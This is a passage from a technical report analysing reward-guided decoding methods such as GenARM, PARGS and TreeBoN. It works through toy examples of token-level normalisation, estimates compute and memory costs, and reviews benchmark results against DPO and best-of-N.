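The token rule starts with A 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the optimum. The reward model gives A a high score mainly because of AA, which the base model rarely generates. $F$ is $0.1 \times 0.731 + 0.9 \times 0.269 = 0.315$ after an A and 0.5 after a B. Multiplying 0.835 by 0.315 and 0.165 by 0.5, then rescaling, gives the optimal probabilities of 0.761 and 0.239. The second token needs no correction, since nothing follows it.

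In this example, the average reward is 1.03 for the token rule, 0.94 for the optimum and 0.55 for the unguided base model. But the token rule also has a higher KL divergence from the base model than the optimum does, 0.31 against 0.20. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 0.72 for the token rule and 0.74 for the optimum, so the token rule is only slightly worse on this combined measure.

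The loss can be much larger. Suppose the rewards are instead 5 for AA, 0 for AB, and 3 for both BA and BB, and the base model writes A after A only once in a thousand times. The reward model gives the first A a probability of 0.788 because AA is the best response. The token rule therefore usually starts with A, but most of these responses still become AB, the worst one. The average reward is 1.15 with guidance, 1.50 without it, and 2.87 at the optimum. Something similar could happen if guidance led the base model to begin a clever proof it could not finish.

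Xu and colleagues prove that log-probability rewards can lead to any policy that ordinary reward models can, but their proof concerns the formula for complete responses. The token rule can also produce these policies, but only with different reward models. In the first toy example, the token rule would be optimal if the reward model gave the first A a probability of 0.761 instead of 0.835. But this model would predict that annotators prefer AA to BB 82% of the time, instead of the 88% implied by the rewards, so training on unlimited preference data would not produce it. The adjustment also depends on the base model, which would undermine the plan to train one reward model and pair it with many base models.

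### When the log-ratio form is exact

In the log-ratio form, guidance multiplies the base model's probability for each token by

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\beta_r/\beta},$$

where $\beta_r$ is the constant from training. If the base model is also the reference model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ also equals $\beta_r$, the exponent is 1 and only $\pi_\theta$ remains. Its probabilities already add up to one at every step, so the missing factor $F$ is always 1 and the token rule is exactly optimal for the reward that the model has learned.

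This exact case has little practical use, because the guided text has the same distribution as text sampled directly from the tuned model $\pi_\theta$. The log-ratio form is useful when the user wants to change the guidance strength or guide a different base model, but the rule is then no longer exact in general.

The table shows the probability of starting with A in the first toy example, with $\beta_r = 1$ for the log-ratio models. The "other reference" is the one from earlier in the report, which gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

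| Method | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability form | 0.835 | 0.962 |
| Log-ratio form, other reference | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Log-ratio form, base model as reference | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Optimum | 0.761 | 0.924 |

The log-ratio form comes closer to the optimum because its token scores average over the reference model's continuations. Both the base model and the other reference favor B after A, the base model more strongly, so the score of a first A partly reflects that AA is unlikely. The log-probability form gives every possible continuation equal weight, even those the base model would almost never write.

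### Measuring the difference in language models

A real language model has too many possible responses to list, but the gap can be estimated from samples. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) does this for a closely related rule. Its method predicts what reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward by combining models already tuned from one reference model for other rewards. At each token, it multiplies the reference model's probability by the ratio of each tuned model's probability to the reference's, raised to a chosen weight.

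This rule also normalises at every token. If $\pi_{\text{tok}}$ is the distribution it produces and $\pi_{\text{seq}}$ is the corresponding product for complete responses, then

$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{tok}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z(x)}.$$

The same identity holds for GenARM, so we can sample responses with the token rule, record $Z_t$ at each step, and weight each response by the product of its $Z_t$ values. The weighted sample then represents $\pi_{\text{seq}}$. This technique is called importance sampling.

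Hamidieh and colleagues did this with models tuned from Qwen3-0.6B, for combinations of two, four and eight rewards. They generated 64 responses of up to 96 tokens for each of 16 prompts. They tested each combination at a strength of 1 and at a higher strength, to compensate for tuned models partly cancelling one another out.

| Rewards combined | Strength | KL divergence between the two distributions | Effective share of the sample | Change in reward after correction | Distance from RL-trained policy: token rule | Distance from RL-trained policy: corrected |
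|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 53% | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 48% | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 20% | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 21% | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 11% | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The correction hardly changed the rewards, which are in standard deviations. The last two columns measure the KL divergence from a policy trained directly on the combined reward, scaled so that the reference model's divergence is 1. The token rule was closer to that policy than the corrected distribution was in all six cases, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at every token is not what limits their method in this setting.

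The token rule is not necessarily closer to the optimum just because it is closer to the trained policy, since reinforcement learning does not reach the optimum exactly either. The last row is also less certain than the others because its effective share is only 11%, so the 64 responses to each prompt carry about as much information as seven independent samples from the corrected distribution.

The result may not apply to GenARM. The rewards in this test were simple properties of the text, such as vocabulary diversity and readability, which build up gradually over a response. The missing factor should matter more when success depends on something much later, such as the answer to a mathematical problem. Differences in $Z_t$ can also accumulate more over longer responses.

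The most important difference is that the tuned models in PoEM share a reference model, while GenARM's reward model has none. With one tuned model at a weight of 1, PoEM's $Z_t$ is always 1, so the gap comes only from combining or rescaling models. GenARM's $Z_t$ varies even when the base model and reward model give identical probabilities. At $\beta = 1$, it is close to 1 if both models put nearly all their probability on the same token, but 0.01 if both spread it evenly over the same 100 tokens.

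The gap is therefore probably larger for GenARM, but correcting it could do more harm than good. Suppose the base model answers half of all questions with "No." and the other half with an explanation of 20 further tokens, each equally likely to be any of ten good options. If the reward model has the same probabilities, the token rule still gives each kind of answer a 50% chance. The formula for complete responses makes explanations as a group $10^{20}$ times less likely than "No.", because each particular explanation has a tiny probability under the reward model.

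A reward model that had learned equal rewards for all these answers would give them equal probabilities, so this problem would not arise. Real reward models start as language models and learn from limited data, so they probably keep some of their original preference for short, predictable text. Normalising at every token removes part of that preference. Experiments with GenARM are therefore needed to show whether the token rule gives better or worse text than the whole-response formula.

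### Reward models trained on unfinished text

A similar mismatch affects the reward models that Rashid and colleagues train on response fragments. Their method chooses tokens with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}} \exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward of the prefix that includes the candidate token. These choices follow a ratio of two optimal policies instead of a single optimal policy.

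For any fixed length $i$, the KL-regularised objective has an optimal policy over fragments of that length:

$$P_i(y_{\le i} \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\le i} \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x, y_{\le i})/\beta\big).$$

Dividing $P_i(y_{\le i} \mid x)$ by $P_{i-1}(y_{<i} \mid x)$ leaves the base model's probability for token $i$, multiplied by the exponential of the change in reward. The earlier prefix is the same for all candidates, so its reward cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, which gives the token rule.

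The same algebra applies to GenARM, with $\log \pi_r(y_{\le i} \mid x)$ as the reward of a prefix. In the first toy example, $P_1$ starts with A 83.5% of the time and $P_2$ 76.1% of the time. GenARM chooses the first token from $P_1$, as if the response ended after that token. Rashid and colleagues argue that no length gives a better policy than the others, since each is optimal for its own fragments. But users receive complete responses, which is a good reason to prefer the policy for the full length when it can be computed.

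Their method, PARGS, nevertheless improved on earlier guidance with ordinary reward models. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT2-large, on dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B, and on UltraFeedback prompts with Zephyr-7B. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored 100 responses for each method. Average rewards were:

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
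|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS's gain over ARGS is large for summaries, but on HH-RLHF it is smaller than the standard error of either average. GPT-4 also compared the responses directly and rated PARGS above ARGS for 73% of the summaries, and for 49% of the HH-RLHF prompts (with 11% ties). Best-of-10 was still stronger than PARGS on the two chat datasets. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated PARGS above best-of-10 only 29% of the time, with 19% ties.

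These results are evidence that training on prefixes helps even though the token choices do not follow a single optimal policy. The results do not test the missing factor separately, because ARGS and PARGS both normalise at every token and differ in how they train the reward model. ARGS also takes the highest-scoring token, while PARGS samples. When Rashid and colleagues made PARGS take the highest-scoring token, its reward on the summaries was 2.06, well above the 1.57 for ARGS. On HH-RLHF its reward was −0.97, the same as for ARGS.

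### Scoring several tokens at a time

The sum of token scores can also guide generation at longer intervals. The base model writes a few alternative continuations on its own, and the scores determine which ones to keep. This approach doesn't multiply the two models' probabilities, so the models can have different vocabularies. The software converts the new text into the scoring model's tokens before scoring it.

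Zhou and colleagues use this approach to guide a large model with a pair of small ones, a tuned model $\pi_\theta$ and its untuned version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their search keeps $W$ unfinished responses at a time. The large model writes $K$ alternative continuations of $L$ tokens for each, and the small pair scores all $WK$ texts by

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x),$$

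summed from the start of the response. The $W$ texts with the highest scores go on to the next round. Once all the remaining texts are complete, the method returns the best one. With $W = K = 4$ and $L = 5$, the large model writes 16 continuations of five tokens in every round.

Best-of-N is a special case of this search, with $W = 1$, $K = N$ and continuations long enough to finish the response. With shorter continuations, the search can drop a bad response early. The search has no explicit KL penalty, but it only chooses among texts that the large model has sampled, which limits how far the result can move from that model. Zhou and colleagues warn that generating more candidates or scoring them more often requires more computation and increases the risk of over-optimising the reward.

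The justification for scoring unfinished text is a result from reinforcement learning that the log-ratio of a prefix equals a change in value. If the pair of small models is exactly trained, a high score means that the response is likely to turn out well, so the search is less short-sighted than it appears. However, this value is for continuations written by the small models, and the large model will write the rest of the response. The small pair might therefore undervalue an opening that only the large model could complete well.

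The log-probability form would be less suitable for this kind of search. The tokens in different five-token continuations are conditioned on different contexts, so scoring the continuations by $\log \pi_r$ alone would favour predictable wording.

In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues used a "gold" reward model both to generate the preference pairs and to score the results. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on these pairs using DPO, then used the tuned and untuned versions together to guide models of up to 8 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, the search consistently scored higher than best-of-16 and the token-by-token log-ratio rule, and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models.

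For positive film reviews, the token-by-token rule at its best strength, $1/\beta = 4$, did better than the search when the models shared a vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing a review's sentiment mostly requires replacing individual words, such as "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on longer passages. Their tests of the search settings fit this explanation. With 16 continuations per round, the best setting for reviews kept one response and tried 16 continuations of it. For summaries, keeping eight responses and trying two continuations of each worked better. The comparison somewhat favours the token-by-token rule, because Zhou and colleagues chose its strength from five values but used one fixed setting for the search.

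They then tested instruction following with AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of GPT-4-turbo and adjusts for length. The two small models were Zephyr-7B-beta and the same model before DPO training. The search raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%, although Zephyr's own win rate was only about 10%. A weak model can help because the log-ratio measures how preference training changed that model, while the large model generates all the text. In the same tests, best-of-N and the token-by-token rule improved the strong models little, if at all.

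The search also worked with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. OpenAI provided this model only as an online service, which had to process the whole text again for every continuation. Zhou and colleagues therefore used continuations of 100 tokens to limit the cost. Choosing among continuations even this long was still much better than choosing only among complete responses.

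Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, use token scores to make best-of-N more efficient. Their method starts several responses, drops those with low scores, and writes several new continuations of each one that remains. In one example, the prompt is a question about whether people in medieval times caught unicorns easily. The method begins with eight drafts and writes four continuations of each one it keeps. It drops the drafts that describe unicorns as real animals, which get low scores, and continues those that describe them as mythical.

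The scores come from the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model. Qiu and colleagues found ordinary reward models unsuitable for choosing the next token. These models' scores for the first third of a long response correlated little with their scores for the complete response, even when the fragment ended at a natural break.

With the same computation, TreeBoN beat best-of-N in 65% of comparisons on TutorEval, a set of questions about science textbooks, and in more than 60% on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55% of the time. These gains come from the search and the scores together, so they don't measure the contribution of either alone.

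Qiu and colleagues also tried different ways of combining the token scores, and report better and more reliable results with a weighted sum of the log-ratios. This departs from the theory, since only the unweighted sum equals a change in value. They relate the result to an earlier finding that the first few tokens of a response are often enough to tell how safe the whole response will be. If some positions are more informative than others, a weighted sum could predict the quality of the finished response better than the unweighted sum, particularly when the token scores contain errors.

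## Computing cost in training and in generation

Guided decoding avoids retraining the base model but adds computation for every token generated. Whether it saves computation overall depends on the reward model's size relative to the base model and on how much text they generate.

### Operations per token

Generating a token takes one forward pass through a model, in which nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with $P$ parameters therefore needs about $2P$ operations per token, leaving aside the work of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. With $k$ reward models of $P_r$ parameters each, GenARM needs about

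$$2(P_{\text{base}} + k P_r)$$

operations per token. The log-ratio form also runs a reference model, which adds another $2P_r$. Several reward models can share one reference if they all started from it.

Best-of-N needs about $2N(P_{\text{base}} + P_r)$ operations for each token the user receives. If a method tries $c$ candidates for each token and writes $m$ further tokens after each candidate, it needs about $2cm(P_{\text{base}} + P_r)$. For a base model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 7 billion, the formulas give:

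| Method | Billions of operations per delivered token | Relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, or a fine-tuned base model | 140 | 1 |
| GenARM, one reward model | 154 | 1.1 |
| Log-ratio form, one reward model and its reference | 168 | 1.2 |
| GenARM, three reward models | 182 | 1.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 2,464 | 17.6 |
| Ten candidates, 20-token completions | 30,800 | 220 |

The extra 10% for one reward model applies when the base model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a base model has 700 billion parameters but uses 35 billion per token, a 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 1% to the stored weights and 20% to the arithmetic per token.

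### Measured generation times

Xu and colleagues timed four methods generating 128 tokens on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, with base and reward models of 7 billion parameters each:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 |
| ARGS | 7.74 |
| CARDS | 87.09 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 |

CARDS generates a short segment of text, scores it with a response-level reward model, and generates a new one if the score is too low. To save time, Xu and colleagues limited Transfer-Q's ten completions per token to 20 tokens each. Completing every response to the full 128 tokens would have taken even longer.

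These times don't follow the operation counts closely. ARGS scores ten candidates per token with its reward model, so it does about 5.5 times as much arithmetic as GenARM, yet it took only 6% longer. Transfer-Q does about 200 times as much arithmetic as GenARM and took 18 times as long.

The likely reason is that a graphics card generating one response spends most of its time reading the models' weights from memory rather than calculating. Two models of this size occupy about 27 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The A6000 reads at most 768 gigabytes per second, so reading both takes at least 35 milliseconds per token, or 4.5 seconds for 128 tokens. The arithmetic would take well under a millisecond per token. Once the card has read the weights, it can apply them to ten candidates almost as quickly as to one.

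A busy server handles many users' responses together and spreads each reading of the weights over all of them, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the computing time. GenARM's advantage over ARGS should then be much larger than 6%. Best-of-N also adds more time on a busy server than on an idle one, which can run the drafts side by side. Xu and colleagues say that best-of-16 takes 16 times as much inference time on the base model. That is a fair estimate of the computing it uses, but a user with an otherwise idle card might wait much less than 16 times as long.

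The timings do not include the base model alone or a DPO-tuned version of it, so they do not measure how much time guidance adds. Either model would need one pass per token, while GenARM needs two passes of the same size, so guidance probably about doubled the generation time in this test.

A direct measurement comes from models that answer questions about images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply GenARM's token rule with a reward model of 1.5 billion parameters. They compare it with the unguided base model and with Critic-V, in which a second model criticises the answer and the first revises it:

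| Base model | No guidance | Token-level guidance | Critic-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 7.9 s |
| DeepSeek-VL2, 27.5 billion parameters | 3.9 s | 4.2 s | 23.5 s |

Guidance added about 17% to the time for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. Because the times are rounded to a tenth of a second, the true increases could be 8% to 26% and 5% to 10%, respectively. Based on parameter counts, the increases should be 21% and 5%, but the second figure understates the added computation because DeepSeek-VL2 is a mixture of experts and uses only some of its parameters for each token. The comparison does not report response lengths, so the times may reflect shorter or longer answers as well as the extra passes.

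### Several reward models or one

When a user has several aims, GenARM runs a separate reward model for each, while PARM runs one for all of them. Lin and colleagues say this makes inference $k$ times faster for $k$ aims. In their test with three aims and a base model of 7 billion parameters, GenARM took 48.39 seconds to generate 512 tokens on an NVIDIA A40 GPU, using three reward models of 1.1 billion parameters each. PARM took 38.96 seconds with one reward model.

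That is a speed-up of 1.24, not 3. PARM removes two of the three reward models, but the base model is much larger than any of them and has to run either way. If time is proportional to the number of parameters, the speed-up should be

$$\frac{P_{\text{base}} + kP_r}{P_{\text{base}} + P_r} = \frac{7 + 3.3}{7 + 1.1} \approx 1.27,$$

which is close to the measured value. The ratio approaches $k$ only when the base model is tiny compared with the reward models. With three aims and reward models as large as the base model, it would be 2. With two aims and reward models of 7 billion parameters guiding a base model of 65 billion, another combination that Lin and colleagues tested for quality, it would be only 1.10.

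The two timings also give a rough estimate of how much time guidance adds for a text-only model. Removing two reward models saved 9.4 seconds, or 4.7 seconds each. If PARM's single reward model also took 4.7 seconds, the base model alone would have needed about 34 seconds. One reward model would then add 14% to the time and three would add 41%, compared with 16% and 47% estimated from the parameter counts.

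Lin and colleagues also timed a method that guides the base model with three DPO-tuned models of 1.1 billion parameters each. It took 58.98 seconds, 10.6 seconds longer than GenARM. Running a reference model of the same size would probably explain only about 4.7 seconds of the difference.

GenARM could probably run faster than these figures show. Its three reward models share the same original weights and differ only in small LoRA matrices, with 1.53 million parameters for each aim. Software could read the shared weights once per token and apply all three sets of matrices together. On a lightly loaded GPU, this would remove much of PARM's remaining speed advantage.

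### Memory

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 14 gigabytes, or 10%. That percentage is higher if the base model is quantized, meaning that its weights are stored with fewer bits. Xu and colleagues used quantized versions of their 65- and 70-billion-parameter base models because they lacked the computing resources for the full ones. At four bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so an unquantized 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 40%. When reading weights is the bottleneck, the time per token could also rise by up to 40%, although the amount of arithmetic rises by only 10%.

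Each model also keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. The reward model cannot use the base model's cache and needs its own. The size of a cache depends on the model's design as well as its parameter count. Tulu2-70B, one of the base models in Xu and colleagues' tests, inherits from Llama 2 a design in which groups of attention heads share cached values. The 7-billion-parameter version has no such sharing. At 16 bits per value, the caches need:

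| | 70-billion-parameter base model | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per token | 0.33 MB | 0.52 MB |
| Cache for a 4,000-token conversation | 1.3 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Cache for 100 such conversations | 131 GB | 210 GB |

The reward model adds 10% to the weights but more than doubles the cache. On a server with many users, cache memory often limits how many conversations can run at once, so guidance with this pair could reduce capacity by much more than 10%. A reward model that also shares cached values would avoid most of the problem.

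An operator can reduce the waiting time by paying for a second card. Both models take only the text so far as input, so they can run at the same time on separate cards, and the software combines their probabilities at the end of each step. A small reward model would usually finish first, so the user would wait little longer than for unguided text.

### Training the reward model

An autoregressive reward model takes about as long to train as a response-level one. Xu and colleagues trained both from LLaMA-7B-SFT with LoRA, for one pass over the same HH-RLHF data. The autoregressive model took 12,162 seconds and the response-level model 11,722, a difference of 3.8%, or a little over seven minutes.

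The training times are similar because both models must process every token of both responses in each pair. The models differ in the last layer, where a response-level model needs only a few thousand weights and an autoregressive model needs 4,096 for each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary, or 131 million in all. Xu and colleagues describe the increase in parameters as "only about 1%", but by their counts it is 2%, from 6,607,351,808 to 6,738,415,616.

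Training an autoregressive reward model takes somewhat less computation than DPO because it needs no reference model. Training all of a model's weights takes about $6P$ operations per token: $2P$ for the forward pass and $4P$ to compute how each weight should change. LoRA takes about $4P$ because it doesn't compute changes for the frozen weights. DPO also runs the reference model over every response, which adds $2P$, an increase of a third with full training and a half with LoRA. If training makes several passes over the data, the developer can store the reference model's results from the first pass and reuse them.

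PARM has a third as many trainable parameters as three separate reward models, but one pass over the data takes about as much computation as training all the separate models for one pass, because each training step processes a batch of data for every aim. In the experiment with two safety aims, Lin and colleagues trained PARM for two passes and the separate models for one.

Some methods also have to run the large model before training the small one. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of token rule to guide generation, but trains its guiding model on scores for individual tokens. These scores come from a language model that computes the probability of every token in the preference data twice, once with instructions to be helpful and once with instructions to be lazy. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this would take about 280 billion operations per token, nearly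 seven times as many as one full training pass of a 7-billion-parameter model. In their tests on larger base models, Shen and colleagues avoided most of this computation by taking the scores from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues report an especially large saving in training time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model took 0.4 hours to train, while three methods that fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter base model took between 6.8 and 16.4 hours. Model size accounts for less than a fivefold difference, and the rest must come from differences in the methods and data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training a smaller model. The 0.4 hours also exclude the time spent preparing the preference data, when the base model answers each question using the original image and several altered copies, then merges the answers from the altered copies.

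### When fine-tuning is cheaper

Fine-tuning costs more at the start but adds nothing to the cost of later tokens. Let $D$ be the number of tokens processed in training. Full DPO fine-tuning of the base model takes about $8P_{\text{base}}D$ operations, including the reference model, and training a reward model on the same data takes $6P_rD$. Guidance then adds $2P_r$ operations for every token served. The totals are equal after

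$$T = D\left(\frac{4P_{\text{base}}}{P_r} - 3\right)$$

tokens. For a reward model of 7 billion parameters and a base model of 70 billion, $T$ is $37D$. If both stages used LoRA, it would be $28D$.

Suppose there are 60,000 preference pairs, each response has 500 tokens including its prompt, and training makes three passes over the data. Then $D$ is 180 million. The table shows how many tokens each system could serve before fine-tuning would have needed less arithmetic, assuming that both approaches produce equally good text:

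| Base models and preferences | Reward models | Break-even, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B base model, one set of preferences | One 7B | 0.18 |
| One 70B base model, one set of preferences | One 7B | 6.7 |
| Base models of 7B, 13B and 70B, one set of preferences | One 7B | 8.7 |
| One 70B base model, ten blends of two aims, fine-tuned separately for each blend | Two 7B | 35 |
| One 70B base model, ten blends of two aims, made by merging two fine-tuned models | Two 7B | 6.7 |

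A service that handles a million exchanges a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would process 6.7 billion tokens in just under a week. For one large model with stable preferences and that much traffic, fine-tuning clearly takes less computation than guidance. A researcher generating only a few million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would save a great deal of computation with guidance. When the two models are the same size, as in Xu and colleagues' timing test, guidance loses its advantage once the system has served as many tokens as it processed in training.

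Frequent changes to the preferences favour guidance over fine-tuning, because retraining the 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about a thirteenth of the computation needed to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter base model again. The break-even count also restarts with each update, so a developer who revises the preferences every few days may never reach it.

Sharing a reward model among base models helps only modestly. In the table, adding base models of 7 and 13 billion parameters raises the break-even point only from 6.7 to 8.7 billion tokens, because fine-tuning small models takes little compute. The base models also need compatible vocabularies. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting the reward model's most likely tokens into text and then into the base model's tokens, but a single token in one vocabulary may correspond to several in the other.

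The benefit of guidance for users with different preferences depends on what it is compared with. Fine-tuning a separate model for each of ten blends takes a lot of computation, but a method called rewarded soups fine-tunes one copy of the base model for each aim and averages the copies' weights to suit the user. It can produce any blend without more training and generates text as fast as the unguided model, which brings the break-even point back down to 6.7 billion tokens. However, each blend has a different set of model weights, which makes it harder for a server to process several users' responses together. With guidance, all users share the same base model and reward models, and only the importance given to each aim changes.

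Memory may matter more than arithmetic, because it can determine whether a developer can fine-tune the large model at all. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's state. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes and a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112, plus the memory that the training text requires. Xu and colleagues say that training a 65-billion-parameter model was beyond their resources, although they could run a quantized copy with guidance. But LoRA can train small matrices on top of a frozen, quantized model. At four bits each, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model would take up about 33 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues trained the reward models in that experiment with LoRA, so the fairest comparison would be to fine-tune the larger model with LoRA too.

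## Quality of the guided text

GenARM did best with base models that had no preference training. With these, it matched DPO and beat earlier guidance methods. Later tests were less favourable, and in one, the same guidance improved a model's mathematics but made its chat answers worse. A language model judged the answers in all the chat tests, and no study in this section asked people to compare them.

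### GenARM against DPO and earlier guidance

In their main test, Xu and colleagues guided LLaMA-7B-SFT at a strength of 1, with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Each method answered 300 prompts, chosen at random from the HH-RLHF test set, in at most 128 tokens. GPT-4 then compared two methods' answers to each prompt and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. The results were:

| Comparison | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) | Score, counting ties as half (%) |
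|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM against DPO | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| GenARM against ARGS | 65.3 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 69.4 |
| GenARM against Transfer-Q | 66.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 | 69.2 |
| GenARM against CARDS | 54.7 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 57.3 |
| ARGS against DPO | 24.4 | 4.9 | 70.7 | 26.9 |
| Transfer-Q against DPO | 31.0 | 5.4 | 63.6 | 33.7 |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9 | 8.1 | 54.0 | 41.9 |

With 300 prompts, the sampling error of each score is nearly 3 points, so the result against DPO doesn't show which method is better. A larger test could plausibly have given GenARM anything from 46% to 57%. Xu and colleagues report much smaller margins of error, between 0.2 and 0.6 points for most comparisons. Each prompt accounts for 0.33 points, so these margins probably measure how much the results changed when GPT-4 judged the same answers again.

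The other rows also suggest that DPO and GenARM are about equal. DPO scored 73.1% against ARGS, 66.3% against Transfer-Q and 58.1% against CARDS, an average of 65.8%. GenARM averaged 65.3% against the same three methods. GenARM's lead over ARGS and Transfer-Q is far too large to be chance, and its lead over CARDS is about 2.6 times the sampling error.

The comparison with Transfer-Q is not quite fair. Its completions stopped after 20 tokens, so its reward model often had to score unfinished text, which Transfer-Q was designed to avoid.

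The test leaves out the unguided base model, so it cannot show how much guidance improved the text, or how much of the improvement came from sharper probabilities rather than preferences. It also leaves out best-of-N, which did much better than token-by-token guidance on HH-RLHF when Rashid and colleagues compared the two.

GPT-4's instructions may also have favoured longer answers, since they listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward. The limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, kept this effect small, but it also left long answers untested, where errors in the token scores have more time to accumulate.

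### A small reward model with larger base models

The second test used Tulu2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model from the smallest one on UltraFeedback, then used it to guide all three. They compared the results with the published DPO version of each model, which other researchers had trained on the same preference data. They also tried ARGS and best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model of 7 billion parameters.

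AlpacaEval 2 supplied 805 prompts and an automatic judge, which compared every answer with one from the unguided 7-billion-parameter model. Automatic judges tend to prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. The length-controlled rate uses a statistical model to estimate how often a method would win if both answers were equally long.

Guidance improved the base model at every size, and beat ARGS and best-of-16 at every size on both measures. It also did better than DPO with 7 billion parameters and nearly as well with 13 billion. With 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the gap between the unguided model and the DPO version:

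$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{GenARM} - \text{unguided}}{\text{DPO} - \text{unguided}}.$$

For example, if the unguided model won 60% of its comparisons and the DPO version won 80%, GenARM would have won more than 74%. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which would change GenARM's share of the DPO gain in this example by 7 or 8 points. The finding that a small model can supply most of the benefit of tuning a large one is therefore fairly secure, but the exact share is uncertain.

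AlpacaEval 2 does not show that people would prefer the guided answers. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2. A reward model that had learned GPT-4's preferences, including any preference for longer answers, would do well on this test whether or not people shared them. This affects the comparison with the unguided models more than the comparisons with DPO and best-of-16, which had the same advantage.

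ARGS also produced gibberish at a weight of 1.5, which the first test used, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight until the gibberish stopped, at 0.4. They did not look for the weight with the highest win rate, so ARGS might have done better below 0.4. However, its text got worse as answers got longer, as expected when a reward model has never learned to score unfinished text.

#### The result against GPT-4

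An appendix reports the same test with GPT-4's answers as the reference. GenARM again matched DPO for the two smaller models. For the largest, it recovered over 60% of the gap on length-controlled win rate and 50% on raw win rate. This time, best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the 70-billion-parameter DPO model on length-controlled win rate, but GenARM kept its lead over best-of-16 on raw win rate.

Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to answer length. Best-of-16 wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4, which they say gives it an advantage on the length-controlled measure. When they compared best-of-16 directly with GenARM, whose answers are closer in length to its own, GenARM won on both measures at every size. They conclude that GenARM is the better method.

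If this explanation is right, the correction for length is too strong when the two answers differ greatly in length, because it should give short answers no advantage. GenARM's answers were also much shorter than GPT-4's, so GenARM should have gained some of the same advantage.

It is also possible that best-of-16 wrote better answers for their length, and that GenARM won more raw comparisons partly by writing longer answers. The direct comparisons are evidence against this, but they rely on the same kind of judge and the same correction. Which method scores higher depends on the reference answers. A test with human readers or answers of equal length would be more convincing than either result. If the two methods were equally good, GenARM would still be attractive because it needs far less computation.

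### Mathematics and chat with one reward model

*TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GenARM independently on a different kind of task. Its reward models were trained on Math-StepDPO-10K, where each example gives the correct beginning of a mathematical solution and two next steps, a correct one, marked as preferred, and an incorrect one. The loss therefore compares the log-probabilities of two short steps, which avoids labelling a good beginning as bad because of a later mistake.

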